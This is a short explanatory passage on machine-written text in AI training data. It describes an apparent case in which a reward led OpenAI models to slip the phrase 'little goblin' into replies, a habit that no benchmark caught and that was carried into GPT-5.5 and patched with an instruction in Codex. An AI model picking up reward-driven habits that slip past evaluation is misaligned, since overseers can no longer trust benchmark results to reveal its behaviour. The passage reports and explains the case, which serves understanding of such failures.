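Much less is public about how much machine-written text leading companies' training sets contain, how well the filters work, and what happens to rare knowledge. The accumulation studies did not examine any of these training sets, so researchers can only infer the answers from small models and simple mathematics.

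The goblins also show how slowly a company may correct such a loop. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so the company added an instruction against the habit to its coding tool, Codex. No benchmark score had dropped, and a single "little goblin" in a reply looked harmless, so the problem became obvious only when people compared successive model generations.
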